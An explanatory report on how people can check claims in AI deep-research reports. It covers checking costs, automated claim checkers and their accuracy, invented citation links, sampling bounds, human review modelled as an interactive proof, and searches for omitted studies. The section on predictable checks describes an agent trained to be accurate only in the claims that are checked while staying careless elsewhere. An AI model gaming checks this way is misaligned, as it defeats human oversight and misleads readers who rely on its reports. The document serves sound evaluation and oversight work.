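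These interviews suggest that checking can take longer than a single pass through the finished report. When an AI system rewrites a paragraph, it can move a citation from one idea to another, so a sentence that passed an earlier check may need to be checked again. The researchers also had no lasting record of what they had already verified. If the doctor asked the agent for two revisions and rechecked all 200 claims after each one, at six minutes per claim, the total checking time would rise from 20 hours to 60.

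Nogueira and colleagues also found that researchers rarely let a language model write a literature section by itself. They used it to find papers, organise ideas and improve their wording, but kept control of the evidence and claims. Working this way leaves less to check at the end, but also saves less writing time. The interviews lasted about 40 minutes each, and participants described their habits from memory or demonstrated them. The interviews are good evidence of where checking occurs, but not of how long it takes or how many errors it catches.

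More recently, McGuire (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested synthesis itself by giving three AI tools the 102 articles behind a published review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Two experts assessed the tools' syntheses blind and found them largely accurate but short on insight, with some unsupported claims, quotation errors and exaggerated statements of consensus. Citation checks miss synthesis errors such as exaggerated consensus. The experts had the advantage of a fixed set of articles and an existing review, but the test had no known answers mixed in, so we don't know how many errors they missed.

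McGuire's test also shows that an AI tool can create work for a checker even when it misses nothing. All three tools correctly identified the 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in depth. But they also wrongly put between 40% and 79% of the other 84 articles, which only mentioned it in passing, in the same group. A checker would have to remove between 34 and 66 irrelevant articles to be left with the 18 relevant ones.

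### Whether AI saves time overall

The most direct claim that AI makes the whole job slower comes from the editor-in-chief of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. These reviews follow strict rules for finding, selecting and combining all the relevant studies on a question. In Nature's *Why AI can’t be trusted to write scientific reviews*, the editor writes that with current tools "the whole process takes longer than doing the work manually".

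Cochrane had been evaluating tools for two steps within a review, screening studies for relevance and extracting their data, rather than testing how people check finished AI reports. Sarkar attributes the extra time to the long training that both the tool and its operator need before the results are reliable. The column doesn't give hours or separate training time from checking time. If most of the training is needed only once, the comparison could reverse as a team gains experience. But Sarkar says the process has taken longer for each review so far, which suggests that at least some of the extra time recurs.

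The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* reports that a typical medical review done manually takes 10 to 14 months, with two or three researchers screening tens of thousands of titles and abstracts. An AI tool could save much of that reading, but people could lose the time they gained if they had to set it up carefully and then redo much of its work to be sure of the result.

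Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) covers a more optimistic paper, which argues that new technologies could cut reviewing time by that much but would still require human oversight. This may be consistent with Cochrane's experience, depending on whether the hours include the oversight and how thorough it is. If a draft takes two hours to produce and 85 to check, the writing time has fallen from weeks to hours, but the whole job still takes more than two working weeks.

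Cochrane is running a larger comparison that could help settle the question. According to Knowledgespeak, a news service for the publishing industry, Cochrane will test AI tools on about 15 updates of its reviews and compare the results with those of traditional methods. It aimed to finish the study in the second half of 2026 and then write up the results. The comparison includes a standard in which two people do the work. When they disagree with an AI tool, the researchers will need a way to decide who is right without assuming that the people are.

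## What automated claim checkers cost and catch

An automated claim checker uses a language model and, usually, a search engine to do the specialist's job. The cheapest checkers compare a claim with the source the report cites, for less than a cent. The most thorough ones search the wider literature and can cost more than a dollar per claim.

### Pipelines that match search snippets

Two checkers from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, split a text into short claims, search the web for each one, and then ask a language model whether the results support it. Researchers still use both. *ElementCheck* (2026) compares a newer method with them, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore on GPT-5.

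SAFE breaks every sentence into individual facts. It rewrites vague references, so that "his film credits" becomes the credits of a named actor, and drops facts it classes as irrelevant. It then runs Google searches for each remaining fact and judges it from the snippets, the few lines of text under each result.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE splits text too finely. From one description of a museum, it extracted "Longwood House is a place" as a fact to check, along with three overlapping statements about the museum. SAFE also extracted opinions, and its relevance filter removed some checkable claims. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state. It reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a rewriting step. It uses each claim as the search query and gives the model the title, snippet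 and link of up to ten results. Human raters preferred SAFE's extracted claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

These pipelines make many small requests. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore makes about 60 to check a 14-sentence answer, which takes around 100 seconds. At that rate, a 200-sentence report would take about 24 minutes, slightly longer than the doctor's invented run. Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a small model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, which was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. But that model was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so it probably repeats many of VeriScore's mistakes.

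### Why snippets are often not enough

A search snippet works well for checking a claim when a single sentence on the web states it, but many claims in research reports have no such sentence. Suppose the doctor's report says that risk rose only among adults who took the medicine for more than three years. The paper's abstract may give the overall risk, its methods section may define use, and a table may list the results by duration. A search result shows only a few lines of that paper, and a careful model can't confirm the claim from those lines alone.

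People also struggle to settle claims from search results alone. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims this way, and their labels were 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and 42% unresolved. When a pipeline marks a claim as unsupported, it has usually just failed to find the evidence.

Another difficulty is how to combine the verdicts. The pipelines give one verdict per fact, but Huang and colleagues needed one per sentence to test them on research reports. They used a strict aggregation rule that failed a sentence if any fact in it failed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pipeline accepts a true fact 75% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will accept only 42% of true sentences that contain three facts.

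### An agent that reads whole documents

DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built, researches each claim separately. The agent first reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context. It writes up to five search queries, retrieves documents through Google, and has a cheaper model summarise them. Summaries leave out details, so the agent then queries each document with specific questions, such as how long the follow-up lasted. If it still lacks enough evidence, it can search a second time. It then gives a verdict and an explanation based on the documents. A cheaper variant checks five or ten related claims together, so they share searches and documents.

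The detailed questions help with papers that are on the right topic but differ from the claim on a technical detail, though they don't catch every error. One report claimed that researchers had proposed training special models to score long texts, and the paper it cited did describe an earlier study that way. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim, but a human expert looked up the earlier study and found that it had only used existing language models as judges.

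### Accuracy and cost on DeepFact-Bench

Huang and colleagues compared the checkers on the 621 test claims in DeepFact-Bench, the benchmark that resulted from the specialists' work. They also tested GPT-Researcher, an open research agent they repurposed to check claims. All the checkers in the table ran on GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged (calculated) | Cost per claim | Cost for 200 claims |
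|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 77% | negligible | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% | negligible | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 22% | $0.18 | $36 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 76.3% | 89% | 56% | $0.21 | $42 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88% | 77% | $1.16 | $232 |

Huang and colleagues don't publish the detection rate in the fourth column, but it can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report. Those figures also imply that about 61% of the test claims are supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have an accuracy of about 61%, higher than that of SAFE or VeriScore.

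The two pipelines flag about as many errors as DeepFact-Eval, but they also reject around six in ten supported claims, so a flag from either one is weak evidence of an error. GPT-Researcher accepts nearly every claim and catches only about one error in five, because it tends to treat a document on the same topic as support. A larger search budget, at $0.28 per claim, didn't improve its accuracy.

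Checking ten claims together cuts the cost by 82% and lowers accuracy by only seven points. But the detection rate falls from 77% to 56%, so the share of errors missed nearly doubles.

Checking the claims in the doctor's report separately costs $232, which is 46 times the $5 price of the run. Checking them in groups costs $42, about eight times the price. Google estimates that a standard run costs $1 to $3, which would make the ratios 77 to 232 for separate checks and 14 to 42 for grouped ones. The checking costs use OpenAI's token prices from December 2025 and exclude any search fees. Most of the checking cost is for reading. DeepFact-Eval reads the equivalent of about 517,000 tokens per claim at GPT-4.1's price, roughly twice the number Google gives for an entire run of its standard agent.

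The bill is still about a twelfth of the $2,800 that one unassisted pass by a specialist would cost at $50 an hour. Better models also improve accuracy. DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2% on GPT-5, although Huang and colleagues give no cost for that version, and newer models may do better still.

### How independent the test was

Specialists used verdicts from DeepFact-Eval to help revise the labels it was later scored against. After an unassisted round, they reviewed the verdicts of three agents, the second and third of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They changed a label if an agent's evidence seemed stronger. The labels may therefore have moved towards DeepFact-Eval's conclusions, including any mistakes that convinced the specialists.

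DeepFact-Eval helped to label the data, but this probably doesn't account for most of its lead. SmolAgents, the first of the three agents, also influenced the labels but scored only 68.8%. No rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden test claims either, and the researchers had fixed those answers in advance. Helping with the labels may still have given DeepFact-Eval a smaller advantage, so results on datasets it didn't help to label are useful.

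| Dataset | Claims tested | Agreement with original labels | After re-examining disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 188 | 84.6% | 94.7% (estimate) |
| ExpertQA (AI answers to experts' questions) | 200 | 55% | Experts sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28 of 30 |
| Factcheck-Bench (AI answers to general questions) | 200 | 82% | 93% (estimate) |

Huang and colleagues re-examined only the claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the dataset disagreed, so their review could only raise the scores. A claim that both got wrong still counted as correct.

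The SciFact estimate also favors DeepFact-Eval. In 12 of the 29 disagreements, the dataset's own evidence didn't justify its label. The estimate counts DeepFact-Eval as correct on all 12, though a badly supported label doesn't prove that the opposite verdict is right. Experts could settle only ten of the other 17 and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on four, and the estimate applies that 40% rate to all 17. Counting only those four as correct would give 86.7%, so the true figure could lie between the mid-80s and the mid-90s.

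The Factcheck-Bench figures are inconsistent. The paper's main text gives 93%, but its appendix attributes 32 of the 36 disagreements to probable faults in the dataset, which would imply 98%. The researchers re-examined these claims themselves, though without seeing the labels. On ExpertQA, 14 of the 90 disagreements were about sentences, such as general advice, that arguably shouldn't have had a factual label. The external tests are good evidence that DeepFact-Eval works beyond its own benchmark, but they don't give a precise accuracy.

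### What cheaper citation checks find

Checking a citation costs less because the checker already knows which document to open. The simplest check is whether the link works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When a link failed, the University of Pennsylvania researchers looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They classed the link as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

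Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of links failed, and between 3% and 13% were apparently invented. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links failed and 3.5% were apparently invented. For Google's, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18.5% failed and 13.3% were apparently invented. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per question, so a typical report from it would contain about 15 apparently invented links.

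Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but any real page that the archive never saved would count as invented and push the rate up. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar test and treats links that fail it as likely inventions rather than certain ones.

This fault is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program for testing their own links, and the share of confirmed failures fell below 1%. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left another 10% to 20% of the links unresolved.

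A citation can link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions, including 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of those 11, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but a language model judged that the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. GPT-5.4's links almost always worked, but the cited pages supported its claims only 48% of the time. The researchers call this factual accuracy, but it measures citation support, because the language model checks each claim only against the cited page.

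Support also fell as the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models have trouble keeping track of facts across many sources.

The scoring method may explain part of the fall. It tests a sentence against each source separately, so a sentence that combines two papers can fail against both, even if the papers support it together. An agent that reads more sources probably writes more such sentences. The method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which the agent may not have intended. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but don't report how often the judge was wrong.

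### Claims that carry no citation

DEER, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, recovers sources for some uncited claims by tracing what each sentence depends on. A language model reads the report and identifies the earlier sentences that a given sentence relies on. The sentence then inherits their citations:

sources to check = the sentence's own citations + the citations of the earlier sentences it depends on

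Suppose the doctor's report cites three studies on page two, and page three says "None of these studies followed patients for more than two years." That sentence has no link, but DEER would connect it to the earlier sentence, open the three studies and check the claim against them.

With GPT-5-mini checking 20 claims at a time, DEER's claim checking cost $3.46 per 1,000 claims, or about 70 cents for the doctor's 200. Grouping also improved the results here. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.6 for groups of 20 and 87.3 for single claims. A complete DEER evaluation, which also scores the quality of the report, costs between $0.50 and $1, at most 0.2 times the cost of the doctor's $5 run. The ratio is so low because DEER checks claims only against the sources that the report cites, while DeepFact-Eval searches for others.

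DEER verifies only the three types of claim that it can link to a source, so it doesn't check claims with no identifiable source, which a reader might most want checked. Its extraction step also misses about 9% of the content it should find. The F1 score for sorting claims into types is below 70, so some claims that need checking will be put in a group that DEER doesn't check.

### What a passed check entitles a reader to believe

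A claim can pass a link or citation check and still be false. Checking it against the wider literature gives some evidence of whether it is true, and how strongly a pass supports the claim depends on the checker's detection rate.

Suppose again that 20 of the doctor's 200 claims are wrong, and that each checker performs as it did on DeepFact-Bench.

| Checker | Claims that pass | Wrong claims among them | Share wrong |
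|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| GPT-Researcher | 194 | 16 | 8% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 169 | 9 | 5% |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 164 | 5 | 3% |

For $232, the doctor can be about 97% confident in any one claim that passes, but less confident in a conclusion that rests on several. If a conclusion rests on five passed claims with independent errors, there is a 14% chance that at least one is wrong. The conclusion could also be wrong because the report combined the claims incorrectly or left something out.

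DeepFact-Eval would also flag about 36 claims, of which 21 would be correct. A specialist would need about ten hours to check them all, at 17 minutes each.

The 97% figure depends on how many errors the report contained. If 40 of the 200 claims were wrong instead of 20, about 6% of the claims that passed would be wrong. The doctor therefore needs an estimate of the report's error rate before relying on a pass. The checker's verdicts alone are a poor guide to that rate because they mix real errors with false alarms.

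## What checking a sample of claims can show

A reader can estimate a report's error rate by checking a random sample of its claims. Medical researchers use the same calculation to estimate the highest rate at which a new treatment could be causing harm. The error rate gives very little information about whether a particular claim is wrong.

### When every sampled claim passes

Suppose that a share p of the claims is wrong and that a perfect checker tests n of them, chosen at random. Each check passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on planning small trials of new therapies, sets this probability to 5% and solves for p. The result is the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

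upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is just under 5% after 59 clean checks and just under 2% after 149. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound after n clean checks is about 3/n. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many checks.

The confidence level describes how the method performs over repeated samples. If 5% of the claims were wrong, fewer than one in 20 samples of 59 claims would contain no errors. A sample that contains errors still gives an upper bound on the error rate, but a higher one. One error in 59 checks raises the bound from 5% to about 7.8%.

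*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of treatments, gives the same 3/n rule but warns that a trial that recorded no harm doesn't show that the drug is harmless. A reviewer should ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Likewise, a reader of a checked report should ask how many claims the checker examined and how thoroughly.

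### The 200-claim report

The 3/n rule treats the supply of claims as endless. In a report of 200 claims, each check also leaves fewer unchecked claims in which an error could remain. If K of the 200 are wrong, the probability that a random sample of n misses all of them is

C(200 − K, n) ÷ C(200, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, use this formula for a different purpose, to test whether a text really came from the model that supposedly wrote it. When they simulated a text with 20 segments, two of them tampered with, the detection rates closely matched the formula.

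The table applies it to the doctor's invented report. The hours use the estimate of 17 minutes per claim for an unassisted specialist.

| Wrong claims in the report | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 8 |
| 10 | 51 | 14 |
| 5 | 90 | 26 |
| 2 | 155 | 44 |
| 1 | 190 | 54 |

If 51 checks all pass, the doctor can be 95% confident that fewer than ten claims are wrong. If 90 checks all pass, the doctor can be 95% confident that at most four are wrong, which was the earlier example of a usable standard for citation support. At six minutes per check, checking 90 citations would take nine hours, compared with 20 hours for checking them all.

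In the last row, the report has only one wrong claim. The chance of finding it equals the share of claims the doctor has checked, so a 95% chance requires checking 95% of them. If the wrong claim is that the medicine is safe for long-term use, a sample of 51 claims has only about a one in four chance of including it, and the doctor would probably miss it. Sampling can estimate a report's error rate, but it can't rule out a decisive error or detect omissions.

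This difference also determines whether longer reports need more checking. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a study of partial checks on AI-generated summaries and briefs, recommends either doing more checks as the number of claims grows or limiting the length of the text. That is right for a reader who can't tolerate any error. Such a reader would need 48 checks for a report of 50 claims and 950 for a report of 1,000. A reader who only wants to know that fewer than 5% of the claims are wrong needs about 59 checks, however long the report is.

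### When the checker misses errors

These figures assume a perfect checker, as does *More Claims, Less Evidence*. The specialists in the DeepFact study probably caught between 53% and 73% of planted errors. If a checker catches 60% of errors, a random check exposes an error with probability 0.6p instead of p. The number of checks needed then rises from 59 to about 99, and from 51 to 86 for the 200-claim report.

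If a report contains only a few errors, even checking every claim once doesn't give a 95% chance of catching at least one. A checker who reads all 200 claims once has a 60% chance of catching a single error. If the checker's misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one rises to 84% with two errors and 94% with three. It passes 95% only with four or more errors, so reaching 95% with fewer requires a second check that doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first.

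False alarms make a report look worse than it is. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, a sample of 59 claims from a flawless report will have no flags only about 5% of the time. The reader therefore has to investigate each flag before drawing any conclusion from the sample.

### Human review as an interactive proof

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models both kinds of mistake together. In computer science, an interactive proof is one in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the answers. In this paper, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

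The main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1% chance of picking a broken one, regardless of the model's answers.

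The organiser keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. One failed check ends the review with a rejection. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by

1 ÷ (1 − c(1 − q))

Here q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. In this example, q is 0.99. To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, the organiser accepts only when the evidence reaches 20, or 1 ÷ 0.05. The organiser also sets a maximum number of rounds in advance and rejects the claim if the evidence hasn't reached 20 by the last round.

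The threshold works because, if the claim is false, each round either multiplies the evidence slightly or reduces it to zero, and on average the evidence doesn't grow. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20. The same limit applies to the evidence, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the organiser has asked so far.

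The same formula reproduces the earlier sampling result. For a test of whether fewer than 5% of a report's claims are wrong, q is 0.95 and c is 0.6. Each pass then multiplies the evidence by 1 ÷ 0.97, so the evidence takes 99 passes to reach 20.

The organiser's claim is much stricter, because a single conflict makes it false. If the organiser does each check correctly with probability 0.9, a pass multiplies the evidence by only 1.009, and acceptance takes 332 passes. Zhang and colleagues also consider an organiser who uses a fifth of the rounds for random draws and the rest for questions that arise in the dialogue. These follow-up questions may well expose a conflict, but they have no guaranteed chance of doing so and add nothing to the evidence from each round. Acceptance then takes 1,663 passes. Going through the list of 100 once would be far quicker, and would settle the matter if the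 organiser made no mistakes.

More checks also make it harder for a true claim to be accepted. The model has to give an adequate answer in every round and the person has to check it correctly, so the guaranteed minimum chance of acceptance is the product of these probabilities. If the model always answers well and the person is right 90% of the time, that minimum is 35% after ten checks and almost zero after 332. The real chance may be higher, because a person who checks an answer incorrectly can still pass it. But the falling minimum limits the useful length of a review. In one of the paper's examples, reviews of two to 11 checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while shorter ones accept too many false claims and longer ones may reject too many true ones.

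Local checks work best when each has a good chance of exposing the error. Zhang and colleagues show this with the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, which a person can test by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones. This test exposes a wrong product at least half the time, wherever the error is. Given the assumed difficulty of each task, a person who runs five such tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. A person who recalculates the whole product could accept a wrong one up to 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target, but recalculating would meet the target if it were half as demanding as assumed.

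A research report has no equivalent of the matrix test. Checking one sentence gives almost no information about whether another is wrong, so checking one claim at random from a report of 200 may have only a one in 200 chance of finding a decisive mistake. Some debate protocols also use random checks, but the limit on what each check can find is different.

Nobody has tested the model on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the fixed checks or the evidence threshold. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 93.5% of the answers Haiku accepted without revision were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of the right ones. A long exchange of questions is therefore weak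 evidence that an answer is right unless someone knows how likely each question is to expose an error.

### Sampling by importance and risk

Someone checking a random sample spends as much time on background details as on the claims that decide the conclusion. Huang and colleagues instead gave their specialists a sample that included more of the important and doubtful claims.

The researchers' procedure first groups the claims by importance, using the 1 to 5 scale described earlier, and sets a quota for each level. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2, so a batch of 40 would contain 16 backbone claims (level 5) and no irrelevant ones (level 1). An automated checker, SmolAgents running on GPT-4.1, then marks each claim as supported or doubtful, and the procedure gives doubtful claims more weight. If a level has too few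 claims to fill its quota, the spare places go to the other levels. Finally, claims are drawn at random within each level, in proportion to their weights.

This finds more errors per hour, but the share of errors in the sample no longer matches the share in the report. Suppose the doctor's report has 28 wrong claims, and a checker doubts 40 claims and accepts 160. The figures in the table are invented.

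| Checker's verdict | Claims in the report | Wrong claims | Claims in the sample | Wrong claims in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted | 160 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 28 (14%) | 40 | 11 (27.5%) |

The sample contains 11 errors, about twice as many as a random sample of 40 would contain on average. But its error rate is also about twice the real rate.

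For the same reason, the share of claims in DeepFact-Bench that are unsupported, 27% excluding the planted errors, isn't the rate for whole reports. The preference for doubtful claims probably raises it, but the preference for important claims could raise or lower it, since an agent might be more likely to overstate its main findings or more careful with them.

To recover the overall error rate, a reader has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the report. In the example, 50% of the doubtful fifth and 5% of the accepted four-fifths are wrong, which gives 14%. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) does something similar on a larger scale. It uses an AI pipeline to find legally regulated data among the inputs to published decision-tree models. A person who couldn't see the AI's labels checked 1,000 of the 19,405 records, sampled to match the sources in the full collection. Based on the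 results, the researchers multiplied one of the pipeline's main counts by about 0.42.

Even a sample designed to measure a rate can lose precision if it takes too many claims from small groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence, then used 200 human labels to estimate its accuracy. A simple random sample of that size would have a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Labeling answers in proportion to the size of each group reduced the error slightly, to 2.46 points, but labeling the same number from each group raised it to 4.56.

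A doctor who cares about both the conclusion and the overall error rate could check every backbone claim and a random sample of the rest. Checking 15 backbone claims would take a specialist a little over four hours. This is a better use of time than 15 more random checks, though someone has to identify the backbone claims correctly. With a detection rate of 0.6, the specialist would still miss a wrong backbone claim 40% of the time.

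### Combining an automated checker with human labels

An automated checker can judge all 200 claims, but its verdicts contain too many mistakes to give the error rate directly. If 20 claims are wrong, DeepFact-Eval would accept about 164 of the 200, which suggests 36 errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to estimate how far off the checker is, then corrects the total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in this case is

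share correct = share the checker accepts − average of (checker's verdict − human's verdict)

A verdict counts as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The average difference is the checker's verdict minus the person's, averaged over the claims both have judged. If a person finds 36 of 40 random claims correct and the checker accepts 33 of the same 40, the average difference is (33 − 36) ÷ 40, or −7.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the checker's 82% gives an estimate of 89.5% correct, or about 21 errors. If the person's labels are right, the correction is exact on average, even for a poor checker.

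However, a poor checker makes the estimate less precise. The next table compares the options for the doctor's report, assuming that 10% of its claims are wrong, that the human labels are perfect and that DeepFact-Eval performs as it did on its own benchmark. PPI++ is a refinement that gives the checker's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Its figures here assume the best possible weight.

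| Method | Typical error, in percentage points | Random human labels that would do as well | Cost of the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 human labels alone | 4.3 | 40 | none |
| Basic formula, one claim at a time | 5.0 | 31 | $232 |
| PPI++, one claim at a time | 3.7 | 50 | $232 |
| PPI++, ten claims together | 3.9 | 45 | $42 |

The basic formula gives a worse estimate than ignoring the checker. DeepFact-Eval would disagree with the person on about 13% of claims when only 10% are wrong, so correcting its mistakes adds more noise than its verdicts remove. PPI++ avoids this, but the more thorough checker still costs more than it saves. It costs $232 and saves ten human labels, worth about $140 at $50 an hour. The grouped version costs $42 and saves five labels, worth about $70. If the doctor is already paying for the checker to find individual errors, the better estimate costs nothing extra.

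It is tempting to save the human labels too, by measuring the checker's accuracy once and applying it to every later report. An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, allows this. It needs only the share of correct claims that the checker accepts and the share of wrong claims that it flags:

share correct = (share accepted + share of wrong claims flagged − 1) ÷ (share of wrong claims flagged + share of correct claims accepted − 1)

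The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which the same judge model had a J of 0.53 for one language model's answers and 0.18 for another's. In at least one comparison, borrowed accuracy figures made the better model appear, with high confidence, to be the worse one.

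The doctor would face the same problem with a new agent. Suppose DeepFact-Eval caught only half of that agent's errors instead of the 77% it caught on its benchmark. The Rogan-Gladen formula, still using 77%, would estimate 12 wrong claims when there were 20.

Fresh human labels don't completely solve this, because both methods treat those labels as the truth. If the person labeling the claims misses 40% of errors and raises no false alarms, the corrected estimate will also settle at around 12. The labels therefore need to come from the most reliable process available to the reader, such as checking by a specialist who also reviews an AI checker's evidence.

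### Clustered errors and predictable checks

Errors in a report often share a cause. If the agent misread one study, every claim that relies on it may be wrong. This doesn't affect the formula for a random sample of claims, which depends only on how many claims are wrong. But it matters a great deal when a checker saves time by opening one source and checking every claim that cites it.

Suppose the 200 claims come from 40 sources, five from each, and two misread sources account for all ten errors. A random sample of 50 claims has a 95% chance of including an error, but the checker has to open about 31 sources. Checking every claim from ten random sources also covers 50 claims, but has only a 44% chance of including an error. The second method samples sources, so the checker should calculate the confidence from a sample size of ten, not 50.

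A checker's mistakes can also cluster. Someone who misreads a study in the same way as the agent could pass all five claims that rely on it, so applying a detection rate of 0.6 to each claim independently would overstate the chance of catching at least one of them.

The same problem arises when someone judges an agent by one report. Finding no errors in 59 claims sampled from the doctor's report is weak evidence that the agent's next report, on another topic, will be accurate. Claims within a report are correlated, so Huang and colleagues treated each report as a single unit when they compared checkers. They resampled the 15 test reports 20,000 times to see how much the results depended on which reports they had. Although the test covered 621 claims, the 95% range for DeepFact-Eval's 14.7-point lead over GPT-Researcher ran from 7.4 to 23.3 points.

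Predictable checks are a worse problem because they invalidate the calculation. Suppose a developer always checks the first 50 claims and trains the agent on the results. The agent could become very accurate in those 50 and stay careless in the other 150, and the checks wouldn't reveal it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training rewards accuracy only in the claims that are checked. Any published rule, such as checking only claims with links, has the same weakness. So does sampling by importance, unless every claim has some chance of being selected.

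The remedy is to finish the report and then draw the sample with random numbers. The guarantees in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper on measuring what a search system has missed, similarly hold only if the system and the sampling rule are both fixed before anyone sees the labels.

A reader can break this condition without noticing. If the doctor reruns the agent each time a sample contains an error and keeps the first report that passes, each new report has its own chance of passing by luck. If each bad report has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one out of ten will pass. A failed sample also still counts as failed after its errors are corrected, because the unchecked claims are just as likely to be wrong as before.

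## Checking for evidence the report left out

A sample of a report's claims, however large, can't include a study that the agent never mentioned, so a checker has to look at documents outside the report to find omissions. Lawyers searching company files and medical researchers screening databases for studies have the same problem, and have developed ways to estimate how much they have missed.

### Why checking the claims isn't enough

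In an invented example, the doctor's report describes four studies, each comparing 1,000 adults who took ADHD medicine with 1,000 who didn't. In every study, ten people in each group developed heart disease. The report gives these numbers correctly, cites the right papers and concludes that the medicines don't raise the risk. But the agent missed a fifth study with 50,000 people in each group, in which 750 users and 500 non-users developed heart disease. Across all five studies, 790 of 54,000 users developed heart disease, compared with 540 of 54,000 non-users, so the risk was about 46% higher among users.

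If the fifth study didn't exist, the four cited papers would support the report's conclusion. A checker who reads only those four papers sees the same evidence whether or not the fifth exists, so even a perfect check of whether they support the conclusion can't show that a study is missing.

A factuality check is more likely to catch the omission, because DeepFact-Eval might find the fifth study while checking the conclusion. But it would have to repeat part of the agent's search, and it would catch the omission only if the missing study contradicts the claim being checked. The sentence "None of these four studies found a higher risk" would still pass, because the fifth study doesn't contradict it.

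An agent can miss a relevant study because its search never returns it or because the agent rejects it as irrelevant. A checker can estimate the number of wrongly rejected studies by sampling the rejected documents. To detect studies that the search missed, the checker needs a second search or a list that someone else has compiled.

### Sampling the discarded documents

In legal disputes, each side may have to search millions of files for relevant ones, and software discards most of them before a person reads them. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a study of when to end such a search, defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents among those nobody has reviewed. In an elusion test, a person reads a random sample from the discarded pile:

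estimated elusion = relevant documents in the sample ÷ documents in the sample

If the sample contains no relevant documents, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on elusion, and multiplying by the size of the pile turns this into a number of documents:

highest plausible number missed = documents discarded × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

If a checker reads a random sample of 300 from 10,000 discarded documents and finds none relevant, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of relevant documents is just under 1%. Up to about 100 relevant documents may therefore remain in the discarded set.

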